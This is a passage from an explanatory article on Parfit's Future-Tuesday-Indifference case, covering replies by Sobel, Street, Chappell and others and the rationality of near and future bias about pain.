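He adds that if these points fail, defenders should just give up the label. The resulting view would still trace all our reasons back to concerns we have no reason to have, and Parfit's argument wouldn't show that it was false.

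Williams required only that a reason could move the person who has it after sound deliberation. A follower of Williams may object that Tuesday's desire can't move the man on Sunday. Sobel replies with Christine Korsgaard's argument that Williams's requirement can't settle what sound deliberation includes. If following the transfer principle is part of sound deliberation, then what the man will want on Tuesday would move him on Sunday after he deliberated soundly.

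### Where the principle applies

The operation will cause the man 10 units of pain if he has it on Tuesday, or 2 if he has it on Wednesday. The transfer principle gives him a reason on Sunday to avoid each pain, but it doesn't determine how strong those reasons are or how they compare with his present preference for the Tuesday operation. If that preference also counts and is strong enough, he could still have most reason to choose Tuesday.

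Sobel mentions a restriction that would prevent this, on which only "now-for-now" desires (desires about what happens at the moment we have them) provide ultimate reasons. On Sunday, the man's preference between the two operations is a "now-for-then" desire, so it would give him no ultimate reason. His dislike of each pain while he feels it would give him an ultimate reason to avoid it, and by the transfer principle he would already have both reasons on Sunday. If they are as strong then as they will be later, he should choose Wednesday. This is what an ordinary hedonist would choose, and the conclusion depends only on attitudes that the man himself will have.

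In the Constant version, when Tuesday comes, the man will want the pain to stop no more than he did on Sunday. He will therefore have no desire-based reason on Tuesday to avoid it, and there is nothing for the principle to transfer. He will mind only the Wednesday operation, so on Sobel's theory he seems to have most reason to choose Tuesday.

This doesn't clearly count against Sobel, because Parfit might have to agree. Parfit thought of pain much as he thought of cold showers. He held that having a sensation we dislike is bad, but that the sensation itself is not. If the man in the Constant version doesn't dislike what he feels on Tuesday, Parfit's account implies that the man is not in a bad state, and the first premise of the agony argument doesn't apply to him.

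Parfit, however, distinguished disliking a sensation from wanting not to be having a sensation that one dislikes. So we might try to imagine a man who dislikes what he feels on Tuesday as much as anyone would, but has no desire to be rid of it. Parfit would say that this man has a reason to avoid the sensation. Sobel could agree, since he thinks defenders of desire-based theories have always had attitudes like dislike in mind. A theory based only on what moves people to act would imply that the man has no reason to avoid it. But it is hard to know whether anyone could be in such a state.

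### Does the force of a reason extend over time?

Parfit had argued against the idea behind Sobel's principle in *Reasons and Persons*, from section 53 onwards. He imagined a defender of the Self-interest Theory who says that the force of a reason extends over time. On this view, because I will have reasons tomorrow to fulfil tomorrow's desires, I already have those reasons today. If this were true, it would refute the Present-aim Theory.

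Parfit answered that anyone who says this has to explain why a reason's force doesn't also extend from one person to another. A stranger's desire to be free of pain gives him a reason to avoid it. The defender of the Self-interest Theory denies that it gives me the same reason, because the desire isn't mine. But someone can equally say on Sunday that the desire he will have on Tuesday isn't his now. Chappell describes the point as an analogy between "I" and "now". A particular person makes each choice at a particular time. If he may ask why he should make sacrifices for other people, he may also ask why he should make them now for himself at a later time.

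Parfit thought that a theory of reasons should be either relative to both the person and the time or neutral about both. The Present-aim Theory is fully relative, and an impartial morality is fully neutral. The Self-interest Theory is relative to persons but neutral about times, and Parfit considered this combination unstable. A desire-based theory that includes Sobel's principle has the same combination.

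Sobel replies that whether a person's future concerns count depends on what kind of thing has the reasons. If we were momentary beings, each replaced by another in the same body, only present concerns would matter. But we last through time, so the man who books the operation on Sunday is the man who suffers on Tuesday, and Tuesday's concerns are his in a way that a stranger's are not. Sobel thinks it would be arbitrary to count only his present concerns.

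Shemmer also defends desire-based theories, but he finds this reply inadequate. He observes that my birthday ten years from now will be my birthday, but it doesn't follow that I should celebrate it today. Similarly, the man's reasons on Tuesday will be his own, but it doesn't follow that he should take them into account on Sunday. Shemmer also thinks that Sobel argues in a circle. Sobel supports the principle by saying that anyone who follows it will serve his own concerns, but whether future concerns count now is the point in dispute. Shemmer grants that a currentist would also be arguing in a circle if he simply assumed that only present concerns count.

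Shemmer's other objections are about cases:

- If all my concerns count because they are all mine, past ones should count too. Sobel considers someone who wanted as a child to drive a fire truck at fifty and has long since lost interest. Nobody thinks he now has a reason to drive one.
- Sobel can exclude the fire truck by counting only now-for-now desires. But Shemmer points out that most of our basic desires are about the future, such as wanting to dance tonight, and it is implausible that these provide no reasons.
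- Suppose I will lose all my intellectual interests and live for making money. I don't think this would be wrong, but it doesn't attract me now. The transfer principle implies that I should already be working towards my future fortune.

The last objection is less troubling if we restrict the principle to agony. Parfit and Sobel both think we have reasons now to avoid all our future agony, and few people would say we have reasons now to fulfill every future ambition. But then a defender has to explain why agony is special, and the obvious explanation is how bad it is to be in agony.

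Shemmer himself proposes that future reasons sometimes count now. He argues that because we often misjudge what we care about, we have reasons to adopt policies that keep our attitudes to the future stable. Under such policies, we may be justified in treating some future reasons as present ones. This argument could apply to the hiker on the cliff, who may care about his later life more than he realises. It is unlikely to apply to Parfit's man, because if he truly doesn't care about his future Tuesdays, as Parfit stipulated, he has no such mistake to guard against.

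### What each side has to accept

Chappell thinks that the transfer principle, even if true, answers only half of the agony argument. It gives the man a reason to act to avoid Tuesday's agony, but he still has no reason to have the desire that this reason comes from. Suppose that on Tuesday he were instead going to want agony, without enjoying it at all, or to want to count blades of grass. Equally strong desires would give him equally strong reasons. Most of us think that the desire to escape agony is warranted and the desire for pointless agony is not, but a purely desire-based theory cannot explain this difference.

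Defenders of desire-based theories therefore have to accept a verdict that most people find incredible, though they can choose which one. Currentists must say that the man in the Switching version has no reason to avoid an agony he will hate. Sobel can avoid this, but only by adopting a principle that other defenders of desire-based theories reject, and he is still committed to Chappell's results about people who want to suffer. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he admits in a later book that he has no "magic bullet" for his side and proposes to weigh the advantages and drawbacks of each view.

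Parfit thought that desire-based theories had a deeper fault and were "built on sand". A reason to take medicine may depend on a reason to get well, which may depend on a reason to finish a book. On a desire-based theory, every such chain ends in a desire that the person has no reason to have, and Parfit denied that such a desire could support the rest. But Sobel points out that, on Parfit's own account of pain, we have no reason to dislike the sensations we dislike, yet our disliking them gives us reasons. So Parfit can't argue that an attitude gives us reasons only if we have a reason to hold it. He has to say that dislikes can give us reasons without meeting this condition and that basic desires can't, and Sobel finds no argument for the difference.

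Defenders of value-based theories also have to say what reasons are. Parfit said that a reason "counts in favour of" an attitude or an act, and admitted that this phrase just means "is a reason for". He believed that truths about reasons are irreducibly normative, meaning that we can't restate them as truths about psychology or any other part of the natural world. He tried to keep this commitment small, and didn't think we need to add a separate property of badness. The ordinary fact that the Tuesday operation will hurt more gives the man a reason. But it has to be a further truth that this fact counts against the operation.

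Parfit thought that nobody could define the concept of a reason, so he explained it with examples, such as the thought that we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony. A currentist denies this. Parfit concluded that some of his opponents, including Williams, lacked the concept. Schroeder objects, in a review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that if so many able philosophers lack the concept, Parfit has less ground for confidence that he shares it with Sidgwick and the other moral philosophers he admired.

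Explaining how we know about such reasons is no easier. We can observe that an operation hurts, but we can't observe in the same way that the agony counts against having it. Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter?* reports Parfit's view that we can just see that we have a reason to avoid future agony, as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. But everyone who understands the sum accepts it, whereas Sharon Street and other currentists seem to understand the claim about agony and reject it. Parfit could insist that they don't understand it, or allow that a truth may be self-evident without being evident to everyone who considers it. If he allowed this, he would need to explain why he sees the truth and they don't.

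## Does the preference still look irrational once the man's life is described in full?

Parfit described his man in a few sentences and expected readers to find him irrational. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that he is much less obviously irrational if we imagine him in vivid detail. She used the case to defend the larger claim that what a person has reason to care about depends on what they value.

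### Two selves at war

Chappell reports in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that Street began with the Switching version, in which the man works against himself. On Tuesday he reasons from different values, so he won't endorse or carry out what he intended on Sunday.

This suggests that our unease may come from what the man does to his Tuesday self, though we think it comes from his preference. He could still be both cruel to himself and irrational. But this possibility makes the Switching version a poor test, and Street turned to a man who has no such conflict.

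### Indy

Street called this man Indy, and he is her example of the Constant version. His indifference is just how he is made, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history. He goes through a regular psychological cycle, and in the part that happens to fall on Tuesdays, he feels detached from any pain. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. Some patients on morphine similarly say that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it.

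Suppose Indy needs a tooth drilled. On Sunday he moves the appointment to Tuesday, much as other people move theirs to a day off. On Tuesday he feels the drill, recognises a sensation he would hate on any other day, and goes on thinking about lunch. On Wednesday he is glad he arranged things this way. He is odd, but it is hard to say what he has done wrong. Street argued that because Indy stays calm throughout, we may not think of him as suffering in the ordinary way.

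### The consistent eccentric

Street called people like Indy "ideally coherent eccentrics". Their values are bizarre, but they know all the relevant facts, and their judgments about what they have reason to do fit together perfectly. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined the best-known example, a Caligula who delights in torture and is completely consistent about it.

These people are a problem for Street because of her theory of reasons, which she calls Humean constructivism. Fritz McDonald (2018), in a review of *Does Anything Really Matter?*, explains that she accepts only reasons that are based on an individual's own normative attitudes together with the non-normative facts. Normative attitudes include her judgments about what is worth doing or wanting. The difficulty can be set out like this:

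1. A person's reasons depend only on his own normative attitudes and the non-normative facts.
2. Someone's attitudes can be consistent and well informed, and still be bizarre.
3. So such a person has whatever reasons his attitudes give him. Indy has no reason to avoid pain on Tuesdays, and Caligula has reason to torture people.

Many philosophers find step 3 so implausible that they reject step 1. Street accepts step 3 and uses Indy to make it easier to believe. If she is right, what matters could have been different for people with a different outlook. Julia Markovits, who also defends a desire-based theory, contrasts her side's view that things ultimately matter because they matter to us with Parfit's view that, when we reason well, things matter to us because they matter.

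Street's theory allows that people can be wrong about their reasons. Andrew Sepielli, in his review of *Does Anything Really Matter?*, says Street shows that anyone can be wrong about what they ought to do, though he thinks this is easy to show. Indy would be wrong, for instance, if he misread his calendar and booked the dentist for a Wednesday. He would also be wrong to choose a Tuesday operation if he had forgotten that the wound would hurt for the rest of the week. But once he has all the facts and his judgments are consistent, he can't be wrong about whether Tuesday's pain itself gives him a reason.

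The more fully we describe Indy's Tuesday, the less objectionable his preference seems, but a fuller account of Caligula's prisoners only makes Caligula look worse, so a defender of Street needs a different reply in his case. The cruel people we know of usually love somebody, want others to admire them, or resent cruelty to themselves, so we can appeal to values they already have. Caligula has no such values. When we feel sure that he is overlooking something, we may be treating him like cruel people who really are overlooking something.

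The defender can add that our values give us excellent reasons to stop Caligula, even if he has no reason to stop himself. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks his prisoners' agony gives him a reason to stop. But much of our horror at Caligula is moral, as it is with Hume's example of the scratched finger. Indy is therefore a better test of whether a preference can be irrational.

### Does Indy suffer on Tuesdays?

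Chappell doubts that Indy has the preference Parfit was writing about. If Indy's detachment makes Tuesday's pain less bad for him, his preference may depend on how the pain feels rather than on the date. He would then have an ordinary wish to avoid suffering, but be unusual in that pain makes him suffer less on Tuesdays.

Chappell points out that Indy's detachment doesn't depend on what he believes about the date. Suppose he loses track of time while locked in a dungeon. One day he notices that he no longer cares about his pain, and he infers that it must be Tuesday. We normally imagine Parfit's man differently, as someone who cares less about certain pains because he thinks of them as Tuesday pains.

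Chappell therefore proposes a third version of the case. The man in this version has the same psychology every day, and his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If he were in the dungeon on a Tuesday and thought it was Thursday, his pain would feel as agonising as on any other day. He would not find out that he was indifferent to it until somebody told him what day it was.

To separate this man from Indy, Chappell uses an experience machine, an imaginary device that can give people any experience its operators choose. The operators offer two options:

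- On Tuesday, the machine will give him the complete experience of intense suffering. They will make sure that he can't detach himself from it, if necessary by brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday.
- On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

Until now, a man who wanted to suffer less and a man who didn't care about Tuesdays would have made the same choices, as long as both were detached on Tuesdays. With the machine their choices differ.

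| Person | Painful operation on Tuesday or milder one on Wednesday | Intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday, both by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hedonist | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Indy, if he wants to suffer as little as possible | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| Someone indifferent to Tuesdays as such | Tuesday | Tuesday |

Chappell thinks this choice presents Street with a dilemma. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering on Wednesday, his choice is sane, but he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. He just never had to worry about it before. If he chooses the intense suffering on Tuesday, he does have Future-Tuesday-Indifference, but he no longer seems reasonable. Either way, we haven't found anyone who both has the indifference and seems rational.

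The first half of the dilemma is persuasive. Parfit could say that Indy is rational if he chooses Wednesday, because on Parfit's account a sensation is bad for us only if we dislike having it. Street and Parfit would then agree about Indy, and her defence of him would not show that anyone could rationally be indifferent to a pain just because of its date.

### What Street could say in reply

Street's theory doesn't depend on Indy. She could let him choose Wednesday and defend Chappell's man instead, since her theory implies that this man too has no reason to avoid suffering on Tuesdays if he is consistent and well informed. But she would lose her most sympathetic example and have to make people comfortable with a much less sympathetic one.

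Street could also point out that the second half of the dilemma depends on an intuition. Chappell concludes that genuine Future-Tuesday-Indifference "seems (intuitively) as irrational as ever". His explanation of why Indy seemed reasonable doesn't extend to a man who will suffer fully on Tuesday. But he gives no further argument that this man is irrational, and Street already knew that many people would think he is.

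The machine may also bring back the conflict Street was trying to remove. If the operators convince the man that it is Wednesday, he will be desperate for the suffering to stop, just like the man in the Switching version. Street could say that we are again reacting to someone who hands his later self over to be tortured. But this time the man's values don't change. He wants the machine turned off only because the operators have deceived him, and if he knew the date he would stand by his choice. So Street can't say, as she did before, that he is working against a self with different values.

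Suppose instead that the operators don't deceive him. He knows it is Tuesday, feels exactly what he would feel on a Wednesday, and still doesn't mind. This may not be possible. If minding an experience is part of what makes it suffering, he can't have the complete experience of intense suffering without minding it. A reader who commented on Chappell's post agreed that the man in this third version seems irrational, but reported filling in details that the story left open and that might prove impossible on careful thought.

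Chappell can avoid this problem by returning to the brainwashing version. A man could know on Sunday that he will be in agony on Tuesday, and choose it anyway to avoid something milder on Wednesday. This seems to be the hardest case for Street, and adding detail doesn't make it easier. If we imagine the man's Tuesday on the machine hour by hour, most of us will probably become more confident that he had a reason to choose Wednesday.

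### Parfit's shift to ordinary people

By 2017, Parfit was relying less on imagined people with strange desires. In *Responses*, he answered Markovits, who took him to be objecting that we would have no reason to avoid future agony if our desires were "sufficiently weird". Parfit said that this was not his main objection. He argued that if we remember being burnt or whipped, then on a desire-based theory what we remember gives us no reason to want to avoid such pain in future. This would be true even if everyone did want to avoid it, so the objection doesn't require us to imagine anyone like Indy.

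Markovits had suggested that a desire-based theory can allow reasons for desires, because a desire is justified if it is part of a coherent web of desires. Parfit replied that desires don't conflict the way beliefs do. When two beliefs conflict, at least one of them is mistaken. But if you want to save one person's life and to save another from going blind, and can't do both, neither desire is at fault. He also thought that we should want to avoid agony because we would be having sensations that we intensely dislike, not because wanting this would make our desires fit together better.

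Street seems able to agree with much of this. On her theory, coherence is a test of whether someone has a reason, and it needn't be the reason itself. An ordinary person judges that the way agony feels is a reason to want to avoid it. If this judgment fits the rest of their outlook, they have that reason, and they can cite the agony when asked what it is. Street's theory adds only that agony gives them a reason because of their outlook.

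Parfit allowed that Markovits might be able to defend a claim with this structure. He distinguished what makes a fact count in favour of an act from the fact's counting in favour of it, just as the Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine but isn't the same thing as making the Moon shine. He thought Markovits could say that facts about our desires make other facts count in favour of acts. But he objected that her view covered only reasons for acting, so that the nature of agony would give us no reason to want to avoid it. Street's theory avoids this objection if it applies to judgments about what to want as well as what to do.

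Street can't say that someone would still have a reason to want to avoid agony if their whole outlook were different. Unlike Parfit, she has to mention an ordinary person's outlook to explain that person's reason. But both theories imply that an ordinary person has this reason, and they disagree only about someone who consistently sees no reason to avoid agony. So Parfit can use ordinary people to question Street's explanation, but not to show that her theory gives the wrong verdict.

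In the same collection, Julia Driver defended another form of Humean constructivism, and suggested that pain is bad only because of how we respond to it. She also argued that if Parfit couldn't explain why agony is bad, his claim that it is bad is itself somewhat arbitrary. Parfit admitted that he hadn't discussed her sort of constructivism, partly because he knew too little about it. But he thought we should expect the most fundamental truths to have no further explanation. For example, we may be unable to explain why no statement can be both wholly true and wholly false, but this casts no serious doubt on our belief that none can.

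This is a fair reply to the demand for an explanation, since every theory has to leave something unexplained. But the man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays might say the same about his own attitude. Parfit has to add that we can recognise the badness of agony as a truth, but not the unimportance of agony on Tuesdays, and he and Street disagree about this.

### If nothing matters in Parfit's sense

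Parfit thought that nothing would matter if his view were false. If even agony gives us no reason to want to avoid it, he argued, we can't have such reasons to care about anything else. Street replied in an essay in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), a collection of responses to Parfit edited by Peter Singer. According to McDonald, she argued that Parfit had treated two separate questions as one, namely whether there are any normative reasons and whether any of them are "robustly" independent of our attitudes. Street answers yes to the first and no to the second, so she can say that some things matter.

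Street found the same confusion in Parfit's treatment of Bernard Williams, who held that a person has a reason only if it is suitably connected to their existing motives. Parfit often suggested that Williams meant something different by "a reason". Sepielli agrees with Street that we should treat Williams's view as a substantive claim about which reasons people have. Williams and Parfit could then disagree about whether the man has a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony without either of them misunderstanding the word.

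In the same book, the philosopher Larry Temkin argued that there are many kinds of value between the robust ones Parfit wanted and the pale ones that amount to nihilism. The kind Street describes is plausibly among them. If someone values her children's happiness, it matters a great deal for her, and she can be badly mistaken about how to promote it. But if Parfit worried that our deepest concerns might have nothing to support them, Street's answer confirms that worry, though she doesn't think they need support of that kind.

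Parfit responded to the collection in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017). According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of that volume, he was deeply unsettled that philosophers such as Williams and Street found conflicting views compelling. He discussed Street's views but concentrated on Gibbard and Peter Railton, who had been more conciliatory and with whom he thought he nearly agreed. The reviewer thinks this let him avoid some of the more direct challenges, and doubts that winning over a few chosen philosophers would remove the worry about disagreement, since the field as a whole has little consensus.

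In *Responses*, Parfit argued that Hume's real view differed from his stated one. Hume said that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good, but he also wrote that no quality in human nature "causes more fatal errors in our conduct" than our preference for what is near. Parfit concluded that Hume thought we have strong reasons not to prefer a lesser good just because it is sooner. But Hume could have called this preference an error because most people later regret giving in to it, or because it frustrates their calmer and more lasting desires. Indy has no such regrets, so the passage doesn't show what Hume would have said about him.

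### Should we trust our reactions to such people?

Indy and the man on Chappell's machine are imaginary. When we read a short description of such a person, we probably picture someone like ourselves with one thing changed, and we may still assume that he dreads what we would dread. Street's more detailed description corrects this assumption for Indy, and many people change their minds about him. That change may not show that their first reaction was worthless.

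But Chappell's diagnosis supports a more favourable view of our reactions. We thought the man irrational when we believed he was arranging his own agony, and we relented when we learned that he wouldn't really suffer. When Chappell restored the suffering, he seemed irrational again. So our reactions followed a difference that matters on almost any view of pain. They would be more suspect if they had changed with an irrelevant detail, such as whether the man was indifferent to pain on Tuesdays or on Fridays.

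Street has a more general reason for doubt, which would apply even if we imagined these people perfectly. She argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what we value. Animals that tried to avoid injury tended to leave more descendants, so we would probably regard agony as worth avoiding whether or not there were any independent truth about it. If so, the obviousness to us that agony is worth avoiding is only weak evidence that this is true for every possible mind.

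Realists such as Parfit reply that evolution could have led us to true beliefs about what matters, such as the belief that agony is bad. Sepielli reports that Street rejects this kind of explanation because it assumes that a judgment is true in order to defend the process that produced it. Chappell answered in the same collection that we may use any of our beliefs when we assess the others, and that realists should reject Street's demand for an explanation that doesn't assume the judgment is true. Sepielli isn't convinced. He says we seem able to give such an explanation of why our senses are reliable about ordinary objects, and we would trust them less if we couldn't. He asks why ethics should be different.

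Parfit was more worried about the origins of our beliefs than Chappell was. He imagined a hypnotist who flips a coin to decide whether to make us believe that incest between siblings is wrong. Parfit thought that if we discovered we had acquired the belief this way, we couldn't justifiably assume it was true. Chappell agrees, but thinks this has nothing to do with the hypnotist, because we should always examine such a belief in light of everything else we believe. On this view, the only question is then whether we find a good justification for it.

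The belief that agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it is harder to examine in this way, because Parfit thinks it needs no further justification. If Chappell is right about origins, Parfit can keep the belief, since learning how he came to hold it gives him no new reason to doubt it. If Street is right, he can't treat its obviousness as good evidence against her theory. She would still not have shown that the man who chooses agony on Tuesday is rational. But Parfit uses our reaction to that man as evidence that some reasons don't depend on our attitudes, so Street needs only to show that the reaction is too unreliable to refute her.

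## If this indifference is irrational, are ordinary biases about time irrational too?

As far as anyone knows, nobody is indifferent to pains and pleasures on future Tuesdays, but most people do care when their pains and pleasures happen. Near bias, which means caring more about the near future than the distant future, makes a patient glad when the dentist postpones a painful appointment. Future bias, which means caring more about what is to come than about what is past, makes her glad when the appointment is over. The treatment hurts the same amount whenever it happens. If it is irrational to care less about a pain because it will be on a Tuesday, it could also be irrational to care less about it because it will be next year, or because it was yesterday.

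### Is distance in time a better reason than a weekday?

Some people who seem to have near bias are only being cautious. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait fifteen minutes for two. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn’t Rationally Evaluable*, points out that the children who didn't wait may have doubted that the later marshmallows would ever arrive. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, defends temporal neutrality but agrees that we should give less weight to benefits that are less certain. He objects only to giving benefits less weight because they are later.

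Parfit ruled out the innocent explanations of near bias by imagining Proximus, who has this bias although he knows the facts and thinks clearly. He often postpones a pain although he knows that this will make it much worse, and he doesn't regret having the bias. Real people may have the same bias without showing it. Suppose that waiting a year would halve the pain of a treatment, and that a patient cares half as much about a pain if it is a year away. He would then care only a quarter as much about the delayed treatment as about having it now, but he might still have it now to avoid a year of dread.

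Henry Sidgwick rejected near bias on the principle that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Distance from the present is a positional property, just as a weekday is. But Parfit criticized the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference and the man with a bias towards the next year mainly for drawing arbitrary lines. Proximus draws no such line, because his concern weakens gradually with distance. This helps him only if distance is some reason to care less. If it isn't, his pattern of concern is no easier to defend than that of a man whose indifference to Tuesdays sets in gradually from Sunday.

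Brink discusses a traditional rationale for thinking that distance in time doesn't matter. If someone makes a sacrifice now for his own greater benefit later, the benefit compensates him, but if he suffers so that someone else can gain more, he gets no compensation. This would explain why we may care who feels a pain but not when, which Parfit thought defenders of the Self-interest Theory had failed to explain. It also applies to the man's operation, since the same man would put up with 2 units of pain on Wednesday and escape 10 on Tuesday. But Proximus can reply that he has to choose now, and that he doesn't accept that a later benefit fully makes up for a present sacrifice.

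### Weaker connections to one's later self

Parfit gave the best-known defence of caring less about the distant future. He thought our special reasons to care about our future selves depend on how they will be psychologically related to us. You are directly connected to your past self when you remember this morning's walk, carry out an intention you formed last week, or keep a belief or a character trait. Connectedness depends on how many such connections there are. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, so a woman of eighty can be fully continuous with herself at twenty even if few direct connections remain.

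Parfit held that both relations give us reasons for concern. Since connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods, he concluded that we can rationally care less about our more distant future. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this roughly the best justification of near bias, though he thinks it fails.

The defence doesn't justify the man's indifference to his future Tuesdays. His connections to his future self don't disappear on Tuesday and come back on Wednesday. If they weaken steadily, he will be slightly more connected to himself next Tuesday than on the following Wednesday. So if the defence worked, we could excuse ordinary people and still call his indifference irrational.

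However, Parfit's account may not excuse ordinary biases about time either. Podgorski points out that a person's connections to her future self don't always weaken with time. A student who is about to enter a brief phase of extreme socialism may share fewer values with herself next year than with herself in five years, when the phase is over. On Parfit's account, she might have reason to care less about next year.

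Podgorski also doubts that weak connections make pain matter less. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagined a twenty-year-old who will die within five years unless she takes a cure that erases her memories and radically changes her character. With the cure, she could expect about sixty more happy years. McMahan thought most of us would doubt whether it was rational to take it, and he attributed this doubt to the weak connections between the patient and her later self. Podgorski suggests she may instead want to finish her present projects and spend time with the people she loves while she still remembers them.

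He offers a case about pain to separate the two explanations. Next week, Jekyll has to take a pill that will remove his memories and alter his personality for a day. He also needs a painful operation, which will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it under the pill's influence. It seems clear that he should choose the one-hour operation, but he would have good reason to choose the two-hour one if weak connections justified caring much less about pain.

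### Is this kind of near bias exploitable?

Ahmed objects that anyone who matches her concern to her connections is exploitable, given plausible assumptions about how connections fade. Some fade faster than others. Suppose that Alice loses half of her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining character traits every day, and that memories and traits count equally. Ahmed admits that these rates are unrealistically fast, but they make the pattern easy to see.

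| Days from now | Memories left | Traits left | Connectedness | As a share of the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 44.5% | 68% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51.2% | about 32% | 72% |

The memories are soon lost, and what is left consists increasingly of more durable traits, so connectedness falls more and more slowly. Alice therefore minds a one-day delay less the further off it is, and she will mind it more as it approaches. Hyperbolic discounters reverse their preferences because they too mind a delay more as it approaches.

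Ahmed uses more extreme numbers to show how this could hurt her. On Monday, Alice values a unit of well-being on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. By Tuesday, she values it at only 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday.

| | Well-being on Wednesday | Well-being on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

On Monday, she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday, which she values at 24 at the time. On Tuesday, she gives up 40 units on Thursday, which she now values at 8, for 10 on Wednesday. The two trades leave her with 10 fewer units on Wednesday and 10 fewer on Thursday.

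Foresight protected Parfit's man from the clinic's trades, but Ahmed says it wouldn't protect Alice. She will accept Tuesday's trade whatever she does on Monday. If she refuses Monday's trade, she will end up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday, which on Monday is worth 86 Wednesday units to her. If she accepts it, she will end up with 50 on each day, which is worth 90. So by her own standards she does better to accept both trades, although she would rather have neither.

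Alice could avoid this by becoming more patient, so that on Tuesday she still valued a Thursday unit at 0.8. Ahmed asks why having lived longer should affect how much she cares about her future. Podgorski replies that rationality may permit this change without requiring it. If Alice's connections will fade at different rates in different weeks, she can adjust her concern accordingly without thinking the date itself matters.

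Even if Ahmed is right, his objection doesn't show that all near bias is irrational, because someone whose concern falls by the same proportion every year can't be exploited in this way. It also doesn't show that the man in the Constant version is irrational.

### Parfit's hospital case

Future bias is harder to call irrational. Parfit imagined waking up in a hospital where he needs a safe but extremely painful operation. He can't have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon, and afterwards a drug makes patients forget the last few hours. His nurse knows he is one of two patients but can't remember which. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today.

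While she goes to check, Parfit hopes that he suffered for ten hours yesterday, although this would mean nine more hours of agony in his life. He supposed that most of us would share this preference and wouldn't consider it irrational. The amnesia makes the comparison fair, because memories of pain can themselves be painful and we have no such memories of the future. But the preference doesn't depend on the amnesia. In another version, Parfit remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. He would rather have had five hours of pain yesterday than two hours yesterday and another hour still to come.

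Parfit had no data about what most people would prefer, but *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* notes that recent experiments support the common view that people are future-biased about pleasure and pain. According to *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective* (2020), the hospital case also convinced the philosopher Thomas Hurka that we shouldn't be neutral about when we suffer, though he accepted neutrality about some other goods.

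The patient who hopes for the ten hours and the man who ignores his Tuesdays both prefer the worse of two pains because of when it happens. If the patient is rational, timing can sometimes justify such a preference. We then can't condemn the man, or Proximus, merely because his preference depends on when he will suffer. Parfit asked how someone who defends one departure from temporal neutrality can criticise another.

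Parfit's argument against the man still stands, because it doesn't require that timing never matters. Parfit claimed only that a pain's being on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. A critic can accept this and still think that a pain's being over is an excellent reason to prefer it. But she can no longer support the claim about Tuesdays with the general principle that timing never matters, so she needs to say what is special about the past.

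### Should we condemn every bias about time?

She could avoid this problem by calling the patient irrational too. To show what neutrality would be like, Parfit imagined Timeless, who is in hospital for a ten-hour operation. When the nurse tells him the good news that he had it yesterday, he stays just as glum, because the ordeal is as long, as painful and as much a part of his life as it was before. Most people will think that Timeless has missed something, but Parfit believed that we would be happier if we were like him, because we could enjoy looking back as much as looking forward, and ageing and death would depress us less. As with grief, he didn't infer from this that our bias towards the future is irrational.

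Phillips counts Brink, Preston Greene, Meghan Sullivan and Tom Dougherty among the philosophers who have raised difficulties for defenders of future bias. Greene and Sullivan argue that future bias can lead to absurd plans. In their example, Jack wins a free restaurant dinner, which he can have on any night that week. If he goes on Monday, he will wish on Tuesday that the dinner were still to come, and he will regret his choice. To avoid regret, he has to book the last possible night, even if the food will be worse then. Podgorski answers that Jack would regret choosing a worse dinner as soon as he booked it, when all the possible dinners are still in the future. If they are equally good, it doesn't seem irrational for him to wait.

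*On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) describes a patient whose future bias leads her to suffer needlessly. She is also risk-averse, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes. On Monday, she learns that she has an equal chance of two courses of surgery, and that she will forget any operation for several days afterwards. The hospital offers her two pills, one that day and one on Wednesday, that would change how much pain she has on Thursday.

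| Course of surgery | Pain without pills | Monday's pill | Wednesday's pill | Both pills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 hours on Tuesday, 1 hour on Thursday | 29 minutes less | 30 minutes more | 1 minute more |
| Late | 3 hours on Thursday | 31 minutes more | 30 minutes less | 1 minute more |

On Monday, all the pain is in the future, so the early course is worse, with five hours of pain to the late course's three. She takes the first pill as insurance against the early course. On Wednesday, she no longer cares about Tuesday's pain. About half an hour of pain remains if she is having the early course, and over three hours if she is having the late one, so she takes the second pill as insurance against the late course. Whichever course she has, she ends up with an extra minute of pain. Knowing about both pills from the start wouldn't help, because on each day she prefers to take the pill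 on offer, whether or not she takes the other.

Dougherty thinks we have to give something up. We could accept that a rational person may be exploitable in this way, or we could deny that it is rational to be risk averse, to be future biased, or to be both at once. Dougherty shares Parfit's reaction to the hospital case, but he hesitantly rejects future bias. He argues that people can change their politics without being irrational because they no longer endorse their old views, whereas someone with future bias endorses both her Monday preference and the conflicting one she has on Wednesday.

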